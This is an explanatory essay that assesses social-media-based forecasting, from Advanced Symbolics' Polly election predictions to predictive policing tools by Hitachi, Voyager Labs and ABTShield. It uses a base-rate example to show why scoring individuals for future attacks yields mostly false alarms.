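Advanced Symbolics, a market research company in Ottawa, forecasts elections with software it calls Polly. According to the Canadian magazine The Walrus, the company draws a large sample of users from Twitter, Facebook and other networks and compares their current posts with their posts before earlier elections, whose results it knows. Its case against ordinary polls is serious, because the response rate of American telephone surveys fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 6 percent in 2018.

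The company's forecasts have been much more mixed than its reputation.

| Vote | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brexit referendum, 2016 | Leave, after a switch from Remain in the last week | Leave |
| US president, 2016 | Clinton wins, with 48.9% to Trump's 46.2% | Trump wins, with 46.1% to Clinton's 48.2% |
| Ontario, 2018 | Conservatives win, Liberals get no seats | Conservatives win, Liberals get 7 seats |
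| US House, 2018 | Democrats win at most 231 seats | Democrats win 235 |
| Canada, 2019 | Liberals 155 seats, Conservatives 118 | Liberals 157, Conservatives 121 |
| Iowa Democratic caucuses, 2020 | Sanders first, Biden second | Sanders first in votes, Biden fourth |
| Nevada Democratic caucuses, 2020 | Sanders far ahead, Biden fifth | Sanders far ahead, Biden second |
| Super Tuesday primaries, 2020 | Winners in seven states | Five of seven right |
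| US president, 2020 | Biden wins 372 electoral votes | Biden wins 306 |

The company also claims successes in Canada in 2015 and Britain in 2019. InsideSources, an American news site, reports that the company's forecast for the top two candidates in New Hampshire's 2020 primary was about right.

The Brexit claim rests on the company's own account. Its chief scientist, Kenton White, told The Walrus after the referendum that the forecast had changed following the murder of the MP Jo Cox, a week before the vote. The magazine cites no forecast published before the result. It also says that nobody else got the referendum right, but Miller (2016), in *The Startup That Predicted Brexit Has Some Bad News for Hillary Clinton*, credits a New York company, Predata, with predicting the result.

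Before the 2016 US election, Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa firm’s vote-forecasting system trumps competition* reported that the software was predicting a Clinton victory by less than most polls suggested. The forecast put her popular-vote lead at 2.7 points, which was 0.6 points too high, while the final polling average was 1.1 points too high. But the company had no model of the Electoral College and named the wrong president. Ottawa Business Journal's *Good call* judged the forecast more accurate than most, which was fair for the popular vote.

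Later reports counted Polly's wrong forecast of the 2016 US election as a success. By 2019 the Ottawa Business Journal was listing the election among those that Polly had "accurately predicted". A few months later InsideSources included "Trump's shocking 2016 win" in its list of Polly's successes, and the German broadcaster DW (2021) credited Polly with predicting Trump's victory. RBC Wealth Management's *Meet Polly* repeated the claim and added that Polly was 94 percent accurate for Ontario's districts in 2018, but gave no baseline.

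The company's best result is Canada in 2019, where its forecast missed the two largest parties by two and three seats. The model's inputs included census data, past results and polls as well as social media, according to a talk summary, *Using social media data to predict riding results* (Davidson and White, 2019). The polls were very good that year. According to Forum Research's *The Forum Poll Accurately Forecasts Liberal Minority* (2019), all eleven polling firms came within their margins of error. On the eve of the election, Mainstreet Research (2019) had the Conservatives slightly ahead in votes but still expected the Liberals to win the most seats, as they did. The company's forecast was good, but with polls among its inputs, it doesn't show how much the posts added.

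On Super Tuesday the company correctly forecast that Biden would beat Sanders in Massachusetts and Maine, contrary to nearly all the polls. This is the strongest sign that its data sometimes contain information that polls miss. Its forecasts for the 2020 general election were less accurate. Ahearn's *Doc examines what Canadian-made AI system predicts for the US election* reported a mid-October forecast of 55 percent to 45 for Biden, a lead about twice the real one. According to The NewsTalkers, the company gave Trump less than an 8 percent chance of winning in the last days of the campaign.

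It is also unclear whether one method produced this record. In 2016 the company's chief executive, Erin Kelly, said its software understood sarcasm and learned how remarks such as "I love Donald Trump" turn into votes. By 2020, according to Ahearn, it looked at how many people were talking about a party or topic and ignored the sentiment they expressed.

### What the forecasts sell

Elections are a small part of Advanced Symbolics' business. In 2016 about two-thirds of its revenue came from shopping-mall owners, large brands and advertising agencies, which pay to learn what people will buy. But "elections are very good for us," Kelly told the Ottawa Business Journal after she began getting more calls. In 2019 the public relations firm Hill+Knowlton joined the company to track 28 Canadian districts. By 2022 Canadian health authorities were using the software to monitor vaccine hesitancy (Wodecki,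 *CES 2022*, 2022).

A good election forecast is weak evidence for these other uses, and nobody can check some of them. During Canada's 2021 campaign, a column republished by Child Care Canada listed the issues the company believed were helping or hurting each party. The columnist concluded that the leaders now had "hard data" for their debates. An election result can show that a seat forecast was wrong, but not whether criticism of the Afghanistan evacuation had stopped helping the Conservatives, so a party that followed bad advice on this would never find out.

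Conventional polls can mislead the press too. Days before Calgary's 2017 mayoral election, two newspapers published a Mainstreet poll that put the challenger 13 points ahead, but the incumbent won by almost 8. Because Mainstreet had published its breakdown by age and sex, other pollsters and academics could object before the vote that the challenger's lead among young people and women was implausible. The Walrus calls Polly's algorithm proprietary, so outsiders have much less information with which to challenge its forecasts.

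### Who got credit for Trump

Many others forecast the 2016 election from online data. RTInsights' *Polls Got the Election Wrong; Some Analytic Models Got It Right* highlights MogIA, an Indian startup's system that analysed 20 million data points from Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Google and predicted on 28 October that Trump would win. According to Miller's article, Predata's forecast leaned towards Trump in September. Days before the vote, the South African company BrandsEye warned in TechCentral of a possible upset. A team at Griffith University in Queensland, Australia, found Trump ahead on Twitter in July, though ScienceBlog publicised its state-by-state predictions only after the vote.

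Another Queensland academic, the computer scientist Xue Li, forecast the opposite result. Four days before the vote, the University of Queensland (2016) announced that he could "confidently call" the election, with Clinton still in front. It credited him with 95 percent accuracy in two Australian elections without saying what the percentage measured. According to Raad (2016), in *How Networked Insights Used Social Analytics to Predict the 2016 Election*, a seventh forecaster, Networked Insights, saw a possible tie in the Electoral College.

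Four of the seven leaned towards Trump and two, including Advanced Symbolics, towards Clinton. If six forecasters each toss a coin, at least one will name the winner 98 percent of the time, and reporters looking for someone who predicted the result will find that one. Earlier lucky guesses make the story better, as in IBTimes' article on MogIA, *An AI system that accurately predicted the last three US elections*, but three correct calls are a short record.

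The ranking had changed by the next election. *AI Versus Voters* (2020) compared three companies' forecasts a week after the vote. Expert.ai came closest. It had counted the emotional words attached to each candidate in 500,000 posts and predicted that Biden would lead by 2.9 points. In July, KCore Analytics had used a billion tweets to predict a lead of 8 to 9 points, and it got several swing states wrong. Biden led by 3.4 points when the comparison appeared and by 4.5 in the final count, which was 1.6 points more than Expert.ai had predicted.

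### Hitachi's crime map

Hitachi Data Systems' *New Hitachi Visualization Suite 4.5 With Predictive Crime Analytics* (September 2015) advertised "highly accurate crime predictions" to police and invited them to ask for a price. The product resembled Gerber's method. It ran a topic model on geotagged tweets, combined the topics with data such as past crimes, weather and gunshot sensor readings, and gave each 200-metre square a threat level from 0 to 100 percent.

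Darrin Lipscomb, one of the executives in charge, was more modest in a Fast Company interview preserved in FOAC's *Hitachi Says It Can Predict Crimes Before They Happen* (2015). He said "we're not saying it's more accurate" than rival products and acknowledged that he still had to prove it worked. Yet in a slide included in Upturn's *What is the system trying to predict?*, Hitachi calls the product more powerful than the method its competitors use.

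Lipscomb and a colleague said social media improved accuracy by 15 percent, but did not give the measure, the city or the baseline. In Gerber's study, tweets raised the average score by about 0.03 on a base of roughly 0.7, or 4 percent, for the 19 crime types whose forecasts improved. Across all 25 types, the average gain was about 0.006, or less than 1 percent.

Tests of the product in US cities were to begin in October 2015. CNNMoney (2015) reported that six cities had signed up, but Hitachi would not name them. Some cities would move officers to places the software marked as risky. In other trials the software would run in the background, and police would see its predictions only after the test ended. The second design tests accuracy better, because officers sent to a marked street may deter crimes there or record more of them, and either would distort the score. Hitachi promised to publish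 the results, and Upturn, a research group that examines technology in policing, said it would post them if they appeared. Upturn's entry on the product contains no results, and the group knew of no independent evaluation.

The company argues that its software helps understaffed police forces put officers in the right places. In the Center for Data Innovation interview *5 Q's for Darrin Lipscomb*, New asked about comparisons with *Minority Report*, a film in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. Lipscomb answered that the model "really doesn't target individuals". But he had told Fast Company that police would learn more about "who's more likely to commit a crime", and the possible inputs included parole records and sex offender registries. The output was still a map, so a wrong forecast would send a patrol car to a quiet street.

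### Scoring people

A wrong forecast about a person can put someone innocent under suspicion. Voyager Labs offered the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) forecasts about individuals. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal nonprofit that opposes much police monitoring of social media, sued the department for its records and published them. According to the Brennan Center's *LAPD Documents Show What One Social Media Surveillance Firm Promises Police* (2021), the company claimed it could judge from people's posts and friends how strongly they held their beliefs and how much risk they posed. It said its software would give each user a colour-coded score for "ties to or affinity for Islamic fundamentalism or extremism" within minutes and with no human review.

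Voyager supplied two case studies and no error rates. One concerned Adam Alsahli, who attacked a naval air station in Corpus Christi, Texas, in May 2020. Voyager analysed his accounts after the attack and argued that his online behaviour was the kind that calls for advance vetting. Much of what it highlighted was ordinary religious content and signs of Alsahli's Arab background. To test its claim, the company would have needed to count the people who posted similar things and attacked nobody.

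Suppose, as an invented example, that police scan a million accounts and that 100 of the owners will commit a serious attack within a year. The classifier recognises 90 percent of the future attackers and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 90 attackers and 1 percent of the other 999,900 people, or 9,999. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,089 flagged people is an attacker. In general,

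$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{s\,r}{s\,r + f\,(1-r)}$$

where $r$ is the share of people who will offend, $s$ the share of offenders that the classifier flags and $f$ the share of everyone else that it flags. Here $r = 0.0001$, $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$, which gives 0.9 percent.

The seller could truthfully call this classifier 99 percent accurate, because it labels 99 percent of the million people correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would be 99.99 percent accurate. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000, and no classifier in the research on social media posts comes near that rate.

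A flagged person is 89 times as likely to be an attacker as someone in the general population, so a defender could argue that police can use the score to decide where to look first. But checking all 10,089 flagged people for an hour each would take five officers a full year, and most of the 90 attackers would look like the rest because they had not yet done anything.

The same classifier would be far more useful inside an investigation. If detectives have 50 people who were close to a crime and 10 of them took part, it would correctly flag 9 people and wrongly flag 0.4 on average, so 96 percent of its flags would be right. That figure is optimistic, because people in one circle post alike, which would raise the false alarm rate. At a false alarm rate of 20 percent, only about half the flags would be right. Even so, using posts to follow up evidence is easier to defend than scanning a city,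 because a much larger share of the people checked took part in the crime.

Voyager's second case study was about Bahgat Saber, a Muslim Brotherhood activist who had urged followers to infect Egyptian officials with Covid-19. The company collected the profiles of his nearly 4,000 Facebook friends and found no "extremist threat" among them. It then examined the friends' own connections and treated those people's views as a clue to Saber's. Widening a search this much makes it nearly certain that something will turn up. If each friend had 200 other friends, the search would cover up to 800,000 people, and a tool that wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 would flag up to 80 of them.

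### Lawful speech, misread words and lawsuits

The LAPD tried Voyager's software for about four months in 2019. The Daily Beast reported that the software let officers watch people through fake accounts. It also reported that the department spent nearly two years trying to agree a contract, and that a spokesperson said the department was not using the product. Meta, which bans fake accounts on Facebook, sued Voyager in 2023 over its collection of users' data. The Brennan Center said the people affected included employees of nonprofits and news organisations, parents, retirees and union members.

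In the autumn of 2020 the LAPD also tested ABTShield, a tool from the Polish company EDGE NPD. The Brennan Center's *Documents Reveal LAPD Collected Millions of Tweets from Users Nationwide* found that a large portion of the collected posts were about police reform protests. The Brennan Center also reported that the department named particular accounts to follow and that the company sent it more than 1,400 of their tweets, most filed under American policing and civil unrest. Criticising the police is lawful, and people who expect the police to read their posts may stop writing them. The department's rules provide for audits of its crime analysis products, including social media software, but the Brennan Center received no audits of these tools.

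Software also misreads words, especially slang. Cahill and colleagues suspected that their classifier in Los Angeles had mistaken black users' friendly language for hate speech. Lipscomb told Fast Company that gangs use keywords he did not know, and that his software would find them by giving weight to unusual words that many people in a small area suddenly use. A new song or a neighbourhood party could produce the same pattern. People make such mistakes too. In January 2012 US border officials at Los Angeles airport detained two British tourists and sent them home after one tweeted that he was going to "destroy America", by which he meant go partying.

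### Police use since the trials

Baltimore's police department told the Brennan Center that it had stopped using social media monitoring software. New York's has spent millions of dollars on social media analysis tools, according to Criminal Legal News, and its 2021 policy justifies them on the grounds of investigations and public safety. The same article overstates the case against such software when it reports that mathematicians have proven it too simple to predict crime. Attackers are so rare that no classifier now plausible could accurately flag future ones, but that does not rule out using the software to make better crime maps or speed up detective work.

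The best evidence that social media posts can help the police concerns events already under way. Jacques recounts that Cardiff University researchers analysed tweets from the 2011 London riots and found that software could detect incidents such as burning cars before anyone reported them to the police, in some cases more than an hour before. The software was detecting incidents rather than forecasting them, and officers can check within minutes whether a car is on fire.

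Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It allows systems that help people assess a suspect when verifiable facts already link that person to a crime, and the ban does not generally cover systems that map where crime is likely. US officials have extended the screening of posts beyond policing. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to search the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas.
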